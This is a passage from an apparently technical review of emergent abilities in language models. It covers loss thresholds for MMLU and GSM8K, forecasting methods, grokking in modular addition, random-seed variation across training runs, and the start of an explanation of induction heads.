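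They therefore trained more than 30 models with the same tokeniser and type of network on one corpus, four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They tested the models on six kinds of task, each with one English and one Chinese dataset.

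| Task | Datasets | Form of answer | When scores leave chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | Written | From the start |
| Choosing the likely next event | HellaSwag, ClozeT | Multiple choice | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, C3 | Multiple choice | From the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | Multiple choice | From the start |
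| Exams | MMLU, C-Eval | Multiple choice | At a loss of about 2.2 |
| School mathematics | GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese | Written, with working | At a loss of about 2.2 |

Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, but on most tasks they did not when scores were plotted against compute. On MMLU, accuracy stayed around 25 per cent until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. All three large runs followed this pattern, including the one with only 1.5 billion parameters. The 28 shorter runs stayed close to chance on the exams and the mathematics.

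A small model can therefore acquire the ability if it trains for long enough, which is awkward for a definition based on size. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. With performance rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, this means

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. The older definition follows as a special case. If the number of training tokens is fixed, the scaling law for loss is L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L below η and solving for N gives

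N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The required model size is very sensitive to the loss threshold. If L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, a threshold of 2.2 requires about 10 N₀ parameters and a threshold of 2.1 requires about 21 N₀, so an error of 0.1 in the threshold roughly doubles the predicted size.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two other metrics to answer the 2023 argument that jumps come from the choice of metric. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the threshold and then rose. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over the four options, began to improve earlier, but a model can improve it without any knowledge by making less extreme guesses. Giving each option a probability of 0.25 yields a score of 0.75, and the models did not get below that before the threshold.

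Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-Bench tasks on which the 2023 critique showed LaMDA's Brier score improving smoothly. They suspect that the critique divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than a uniform guess.

The check was not repeated on the two mathematics sets. GSM8K consists of word problems that take several written steps, and a model gets credit only if its final answer is right. The mathematics threshold may therefore be partly an effect of exact-match scoring.

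### Why one value of loss might unlock several tasks

The four tasks with the same threshold are not independent, because C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart to MMLU and GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K. This leaves the threshold shared by exams and mathematics to explain. The evidence for it comes from three training runs, one at each model size, and MMLU scores near a threshold can also differ between random seeds. Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published models, but Pythia, a family of open models, never scores above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

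The figure of 2.2 is meaningful only for this corpus and tokeniser. Suppose a tokeniser cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 2.2, for a total of 550. Another tokeniser that cuts the passage into 200 longer tokens would give an average of 2.75 for an equally good prediction. The average also changes if the corpus contains more code or repetition. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

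If each family of models has its own threshold, pooling many families should smooth out any sharp transition in scores. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models from a public leaderboard. Scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, changed continuously, with no sharp transition. This result is equally consistent with families having different thresholds and with no threshold at all.

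Even a loss threshold that held for every model family would need an explanation. Models trained on the same text may learn similar things in a similar order, with larger models needing fewer tokens for each. Loss would then indicate how far a model has progressed through this sequence without causing any of the steps, just as a child's height predicts whether the child can read but doesn't cause it. Berti and colleagues similarly call the evidence correlational and suspect that something else causes both the fall in loss and the new abilities.

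They also describe an experiment that suggests one such cause, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the validation loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce it.

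Their explanation treats the model as a store of limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces the loss most.

1. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with model size M as A·M^(−α) + C.
2. The benefit of giving web text one more unit of capacity is then proportional to M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows.
3. The benefit of storing a biographical fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, which is the biographies' share r of the mixture times the fact's frequency p within them.
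4. Storing the fact becomes worthwhile once r·p exceeds M^(−α−1), apart from a constant, so the critical share is proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)).

With α = 0.3, doubling a model's size lets it store facts that are about 2.5 times rarer. The theory explains the threshold, because it derives the abrupt change from a smooth scaling law and predicts how the threshold moves. It works best for facts that appear about equally often. Exam questions draw on facts of very different frequencies, which should become worth storing one after another as models grow, so the theory does not yet explain why overall MMLU scores show a single bend.

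### Learning the answer format

Alternatively, models may have learned many of the answers before the threshold but be unable to express them. An MMLU prompt usually contains a few solved questions followed by a new one. The model has to infer from the examples that it should reply with a letter, and connect each letter with the text of an option. A model could have learned that heat does not flow from cold to hot without outside energy, yet still choose among A, B, C and D at random. Once it mastered the format, everything it had already learned would raise its score at once. This would explain why accuracy improves on so many unrelated questions together.

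The results of Du and colleagues show that format alone does not explain the threshold. RACE, like MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions and was tested with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it improve from the start. GSM8K is not multiple-choice, yet it has the same threshold as MMLU. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between RACE and MMLU to difficulty, saying that RACE is easier because it supplies a passage containing the information the model needs. That is plausible, but they have no measure of difficulty that would have predicted which tasks have a threshold.

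The format may still be one of several things a model needs. Berti and colleagues report an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training Llama 2, an English-centred model with 7 billion parameters, on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other on a mixture with 20 per cent English. Both ended with almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other's score never rose sharply.

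Elhady and colleagues traced the gap to in-context learning, the ability to do a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. They gave both versions symbolic puzzles, such as picking the largest number in a list, with only examples to show the task. Within 2,000 steps the version without English had lost nearly all its ability to do them, while the other kept more than 94 per cent of its original performance. Keeping a running average of the weights, which limits how far they move, restored the gains on the multiple-choice tests even with no English text in training.

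This result contradicts Du and colleagues only in part, although Berti and colleagues call the contradiction direct. Du and colleagues claim that equal loss brings equal ability for a fixed corpus, and these two versions trained on different mixtures. The experiment shows that one version of a model can predict text as well as another and still do worse on an exam because it has stopped learning from the examples in its prompt. It does not test whether lacking this skill also holds back a model that is learning English for the first time.

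### Moving the threshold by finetuning

Finetuning is further training on examples of a task, so it should teach a model the format directly. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on either MMLU questions or GSM8K problems. MMLU has no training set, so they finetuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions.

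Before finetuning, the checkpoints showed the familiar bend in accuracy as loss fell. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice benchmark, the bend remained when Snell and colleagues used a continuous metric based on probabilities. This supports Du and colleagues' findings with a different family of models. After finetuning, the bend moved to a higher loss, so weaker models now performed above the floor. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss again performed similarly.

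The bend persists after finetuning, which is the best evidence that format alone does not explain the MMLU threshold. Thousands of practice questions are surely enough to teach a model to answer with one of four letters, but the weakest checkpoints still improved only slightly. Snell and colleagues attribute that gain largely to trivial features of the finetuning data. The threshold also kept moving as they added more finetuning examples.

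Snell and colleagues use this movement to predict where the threshold lies for a model without finetuning. They describe accuracy with a flat line that turns into a slope:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the floor, A is the steepness of the slope and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. They then let E depend on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

with constants k, α and C (this α has nothing to do with the exponent in the scaling law for loss). They fit everything together on models that are still at chance without finetuning. Finally, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off the predicted threshold. The most informative runs are those with the fewest finetuning examples that still produce a bend, often a few hundred.

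On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical), the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases, models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold were enough to predict it. The method therefore addresses when an ability will first appear, which forecasts from visible scores leave open. But an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size, as the earlier calculation showed, and a factor of four in compute is a modest lead. Snell and colleagues validated the method on benchmarks that larger open models had already mastered, so they knew that a threshold existed. Applying it to a new task requires suitable finetuning examples and the assumption that the ability will eventually appear.

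### The probability of the wrong options

Above the threshold, multiple-choice scores remain harder to forecast than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the result for a single question tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's predictions into an accuracy score.

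Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write next. This is converted to an ordinary probability and divided by the total probability of the available options. Finally, the answer is marked right or wrong. On the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the division, the correlation was that high for only about 40 per cent. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened it further.

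The division makes performance harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. We could not predict whether the model will answer correctly from the 0.4 alone, even if we had forecast that number perfectly.

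The probabilities of the right and wrong options usually both rise with compute, as Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and for a tempting wrong option from 0.002 to 0.2. The log-probability of the right option has risen by 4.6, but the wrong option is still twice as probable. The model has become much better at recognising what an answer looks like, but no better at choosing between the two. Learning the format would produce this pattern, but so could learning more of the subject's vocabulary.

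Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may change the answer on some questions but not others, and these effects do not cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues also find that the Brier score does not restore the lost predictability, since it too depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the lesson of the 2023 critique, also led by Schaeffer, because a continuous metric can still be hard to predict. They propose forecasting the probability of every option on every question separately, but the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude at a given probability for the right one, and they leave open whether such forecasts would work.

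### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Splitting MMLU by difficulty, as Zhao would recommend, shows opposite trends that the flat average hides. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, based on how well models below the threshold did on each question. They measured success as −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options.

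As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose for good. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, and the overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions stopped falling. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks.

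They suggest that on the hard questions, models first learn a simpler task that leads them to wrong answers. One MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this answer an average probability of only 0.18, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no negation. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse on this question than one that guesses.

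Their explanation for the easy questions is less convincing. They compare the temporary decline to double descent, in which, as a network grows, its errors on new data fall, rise when it begins to overfit its training data, and then fall again. But large language models seldom overfit in this way. Du and colleagues note that such models usually underfit their training data, and more than 93 per cent of the documents in the team's own corpus appeared only once.

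The sorting may also create part of the pattern. Wu and Lo classify questions as easy if models below the threshold did well on them on average. Some of that success will come from luck or a shared bias, such as one towards the first option. In their example of a very easy question, about public support for the Social Security Act in 1935, small models gave the four options average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, in order of appearance. A bias towards early letters would produce the same numbers without any knowledge of history. When larger models lose such a bias, their scores will fall on the questions selected as easy and rise on those where the bias lowered scores. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would show how much of the effect remains.

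Wu and Lo also used the pattern in a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, then extend both curves and average them. The forecast followed the later rise in accuracy better than a standard S-shaped curve on MMLU, a Persian question-answering task and BIG-Bench arithmetic. But they identified each threshold by eye from the full data and chose the flexibility of the two curves to suit shapes they had already seen. A forecaster with results from only the small models would not have this information.

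### How well researchers can forecast scores

Forecasting methods that work on selected benchmarks do not work on most. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test scores to loss. Only 18 (39 per cent) followed the simple curve that such forecasts assume. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models tested, in which case more capable models could still reach a threshold.

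The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on the C4 corpus, models trained on another corpus, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and on three of them the groups' results showed clearly different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other's. The experiments differed in the number of answer options, among other details.

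Across model families, loss on general text is a poor guide even to which model is better. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation between the models' loss on web text and their benchmark scores averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers replaced the web text with worked solutions written by stronger models, and recorded statistics such as how highly each model ranked each successive token of the solution and how uncertain it was. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps in a solution.

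They combined 80 such statistics into one score and tested it on benchmarks left out of the fitting. The rank correlation rose to 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single statistic chosen in the same way. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. The ranking method's weights must be fitted on models and benchmarks with known scores, and a good ranking does not show whether the best model will solve 5 per cent of the problems or 50. The method also requires good solutions, which for a task beyond every current model would have to come from human experts.

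Poor training of small models can make even a forecast of loss unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters while varying their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law for loss. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at every size will therefore tend to underestimate the small models and overestimate the benefit of scale.

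Lourie and colleagues infer abilities from loss by relying on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities when trained on the same data. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extend a curve to much larger models. Their largest model is smaller than the smallest model Du and colleagues trained, which never scored above chance on MMLU. Experiments at this scale can help predict a larger model's loss, but researchers need other evidence to predict the loss at which its exam scores will start to rise.

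## Small networks learning addition

Researchers can study very small networks in ways that would be far too laborious or expensive for GPT-3. They can work out what almost every part of a one-layer network does, or train the same network hundreds of times to see how much the results depend on chance. Two studies of addition, one of each kind, have changed how researchers think about abilities that appear suddenly.

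### Grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, moving 60 places forward from 70 passes the top and ends at 17, because 70 + 60 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17. Experimenters train a network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and test it on the rest. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 70 comes after 69. A network can memorise the training sums, but this does not help it with the others, where a random guess is right less than 1 per cent of the time.

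In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which, leaving zero aside, is the same problem as subtraction on a dial with 96 positions, with the numbers relabelled. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to do as well on the examples it had not seen. They called this late generalisation grokking.

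The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, 1 per cent less training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared, and performance on the training and test examples improved together. Networks trained on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table for training.

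### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what changes inside a network when it groks. They reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible sums.

1. The network turns each number *a* into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle's cosine and sine.
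2. It adds the angles of the two numbers with the school identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if *c* is right and smaller otherwise.

With k = 1, the number 70 becomes an angle of 223.0° and 60 becomes 191.2°. The angles add up to 414.2°, which points the same way as 54.2°, the angle for 17. The wrap-around at 113 needs no separate rule because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

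With only one frequency, the right answer, 17, would score barely higher than the wrong answer 18. The two are only 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervening in the network. When they removed everything but the five frequencies from its outputs, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they blocked the ten internal directions that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. This network fits the definition of emergence by Krakauer and colleagues much better than OthelloGPT does, because a rule with five frequencies replaces a table of 12,769 sums and the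 interventions show that the network relies on that rule.

### Memorising, circuit formation and clean-up

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier checkpoints. They calculated a restricted loss, with only the five frequencies left in the outputs, and an excluded loss on the training sums, with only those five removed. Removing the five frequencies should raise the loss a lot if the network is using the rotations, but only a little if it has memorised the training sums.

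| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training sums without using the five frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the rotations take over | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade and the weights shrink sharply | Falls suddenly |

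The jump in test performance therefore came after the network had built the general circuit. Until the clean-up, the memorising part presumably still produced high-confidence wrong answers to unseen sums, which outweighed the output of the rotations.

The test loss also fell abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump. Only measures based on the mechanism itself changed gradually, and even these weren't perfectly smooth. The restricted loss bent at about the point where grokking began, and a measure of how few frequencies the weights use rose sharply during the clean-up.

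These measures do not predict the jump. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the network would end up with. They say they cannot predict when the transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Wei made the same objection to Schaeffer's smooth curves, and a better understanding of the mechanism hasn't yet resolved it.

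### Why the general circuit wins

A network that already gets every training sum right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. Training then minimises

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its right answers, which usually takes larger weights. The second term makes larger weights costly. A circuit is efficient if it produces a lot of confidence from small weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

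Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network must store each new sum. The rotations handle new sums with no extra weight. Suppose that, to reach a certain level of confidence, the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 units per training sum. Memorising then needs less squared weight below 1,000 sums and more above. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size. Doubling λ doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it does not change the threshold.

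Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a toy simulation with two adjustable lookup tables, one general and one memorised, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both tables learned at the same speed. Generalisation never happened when the general table was the less efficient one.

The theory led to predictions that nobody had tested. One was that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a subset smaller than the critical size, even though it saw no new examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. As the subset got smaller, test accuracy fell sharply from 100 per cent to near zero, and the fall happened at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks stuck between memorising and generalising, by training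 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six still had middling test accuracy long after fitting their training data. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it, so ungrokking is the more convincing result.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues trained their division example without it, and the network still grokked. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent alone is also biased toward efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. They also leave open why networks learn the general circuit more slowly.

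### A rival explanation

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. A network can sometimes fit its training data through tiny changes to many weights, which leave its internal features almost as they were at the random start. In this "lazy" regime its output is close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

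where w₀ stands for the starting weights, w for the current ones and ∇f for the slope of the output with respect to the weights. The network is then a linear model in its weights, with fixed features. In the "rich" regime the features themselves change to suit the task. Grokking occurs when a network fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later.

The simplest example is learning a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, whereas one that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, the lazy network needs roughly 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network roughly 100. A network trained on 1,000 examples can fit them early but will generalise only once its features change. If there are enough examples for the lazy solution to generalise, there is no delay between fitting and generalising.

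Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while the total size of its weights grew, which no theory based on shrinking weights can explain. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing a constant that multiplied the network's output. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy. Adjusting this constant alone also removed grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

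The two accounts may be largely compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow one that leads to the rich solution, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the change. Kumar and colleagues explain the delay better, but their account gives no obvious reason for ungrokking, in which a network that has learned good features loses them when the training set shrinks. Circuit efficiency predicts this loss. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether changes in weight size cause the delayed generalisation or merely accompany it.

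### Long addition with 200 random seeds

Grokking happens within a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) compare many runs, using ordinary addition and networks of different sizes. At each size, they trained 200 transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits, with an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They wrote each answer starting with the units, and had markers to show which digits belonged together.

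At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that added 40-digit numbers well and those that nearly always failed, although all had the same design and training data. As the networks grew, the share that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those successful runs both rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped.

As an invented example, suppose that every run scores either 0 or 90 per cent, and that the chance of scoring 90 per cent rises steadily across four network sizes.

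| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 55% | 49.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one network at each size will see a single clean jump from 0 to 90 about 39 per cent of the time. About half the time, the score will drop at some point as size increases. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights of a large network have no meaningful relation to those of a small one. Zhao and colleagues found that they could get either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line by picking seeds from their own data.

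They then replaced exact match with a loss-based metric. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, and averaged these values over the test. Unlike with edit distance, easy digits cannot mask a failure on a hard one. The results still formed two groups. The 2023 critique is therefore right that a gradual change can lie behind a jump, but here the gradual change is in the probability of success, and individual networks differ in whether they can do the task.

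Zhao and colleagues trained these networks without weight decay, so the basic version of the circuit efficiency theory can't explain the split. They do not identify how the successful networks differ internally.

### The smallest network that can learn the task

One change with size was abrupt even across 200 seeds. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight attention heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at a larger size. A study with one run per size would probably find that larger size, mistake it for the minimum, and conclude that smaller networks cannot learn to add, when they can but rarely do.

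A counting task, in which the network lists the numbers from one value to another, gave a clearer case of a hard limit. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none generalised to sequences twice as long, whatever their width or random seed. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that some computations need a minimum number of layers, though Zhao and colleagues found the limit by experiment and did not derive it from the task.

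Counting also produced a U-shaped curve. As four-layer networks became wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered. The dip came from a lower chance of success, since the average among successful runs rose throughout. Wu and Lo attributed U-shaped curves on exam questions to the difficulty of the questions, but in plots with few runs per size, a drop in the chance of success could also produce a dip.

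### Reinitialised language models on MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from the openly available Qwen2.5 language models instead. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitialisations per mixture, although an appendix gives 20, apparently for some of the runs with the larger model.

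When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, every copy scored around the guessing level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no near-zero group with the 10 per cent mixture. The smaller model's split also appeared in its loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth group.

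A score of zero on a four-option test means the model is not answering with a valid letter. The jump in this experiment therefore mostly reflects a change from failing to use the format to guessing. The threshold that Du and colleagues found comes later, where models begin to do better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues show that whether a damaged model relearns the format can depend on chance, but not that chance determines when a model first learns enough to pass an exam. All the copies also shared the lower layers of one pretrained model, along with most of its knowledge. Eighty models trained from scratch might vary more, or in other ways.

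A smaller experiment trained language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. For "The dog that isn't barking can swim", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Can the dog that isn't barking swim?"), whereas a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary. The training questions fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

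### Three kinds of suddenness

The experiments with addition and Qwen2.5 separate changes that a plot of score against model size usually runs together.

| What varies | What changes abruptly | What changes gradually or stays in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, in one network | Accuracy and loss on unseen sums | The strength of the general circuit |
| Scale, across many networks | Whether any run succeeds, and later the most common score | The chance of success above the minimum capacity |
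| Random seed, at one size | Whether a given network can do the task | Loss on ordinary text |

If only the largest of several models can do a task, the smaller ones may have lacked the capacity, needed more training, or had unlucky random seeds. Checkpoints can show whether a smaller model was still improving when training stopped, and training it with more seeds can show how often it succeeds. Ungrokking shows that there can also be a threshold in the amount of data, which would look like a threshold in model size if developers increased both together.

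### From small networks to large ones

Some of this should carry over to large language models, because they are also transformers trained by gradient descent and can often fit the same data by either a shortcut or a general rule. What some models in the Pythia family learn also depends on the random seed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules.

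But they had to induce it deliberately by using unusually large starting weights. *Position* (2025) goes further and describes grokking as a special case that arises when a network is badly initialised and that better settings can eliminate. Developers of large models tune such settings carefully.

The lack of repetition in language model training is a bigger obstacle. A network groks after going through a small dataset thousands of times, whereas language models see most of their text only once or a few times. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because training and test loss then fall together. Language models could still memorise passages that recur often, so they might grok some narrow skill.

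According to Varma and colleagues, the transition in modular addition is sharp only if there are no solutions between a memorised table and a fully general rule. Predicting text, however, draws on many circuits of differing speed and efficiency, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and a model with many intermediate solutions could improve by small steps. We also cannot assume that GPT-3 adds by rotation because a one-layer network does, since GPT-3 learned addition from text and its sums have ordinary decimal digits and carries.

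Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, nevertheless propose a direct link between grokking and emergence with scale. They suppose that a network first finds a shortcut with large weights, and that weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a structured solution. Each step removes a fixed fraction γ of the squared weights, so the delay is roughly

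T ≈ (1/γ) × log(V₁/V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights in the shortcut and the structured solution. If γ is 0.001, a ratio of 10 gives about 2,300 steps and a ratio of 100 gives about 4,600. Now suppose that the ratio falls as models grow, while all of them train for the same number of steps. Below some size, training ends before the transition, and above it the ability appears. A jump over training time would then become a jump over scale.

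Truong and Truong call this a "theoretical conjecture" and have not tested it on language models. The evidence for its parts is mixed. In their own experiment with images whose coloured borders revealed the label, the delay did not shrink in proportion to the strength of weight decay, as the formula requires. The argument is also inconsistent. Their theorem requires the shortcut to have the larger weights, but their discussion of language models gives it the smaller ones, in which case weight decay would keep a model at the shortcut. The networks of Kumar and colleagues that grokked while their weights grew also count against the conjecture. Testing it would take relatively little compute, since Truong and Truong suggest that models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters would be large enough. The conjecture predicts that stronger weight decay will make an ability appear in smaller models,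 and that a model's weights will peak and begin to shrink before its score jumps.

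## Copying from context and the attention heads behind it

The network that adds by rotation learned only one task, but in models trained on ordinary text, researchers have also found a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. The pair forms abruptly during training, so it shows what can change inside a language model when it gains an ability.

### How an induction head works

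An attention head moves information between positions in a text. For the current token, the head computes a query, a list of numbers that describes what would be relevant. Every token up to that point has a key, which describes what is stored at its position. The head scores how well each key matches the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern, and draws information from the tokens in those proportions.

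Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other tokens, then A again. A might be "Ada" and B "Brandt", the surname of a person who appears nowhere in the training data. Two attention heads are enough to predict that B comes next.

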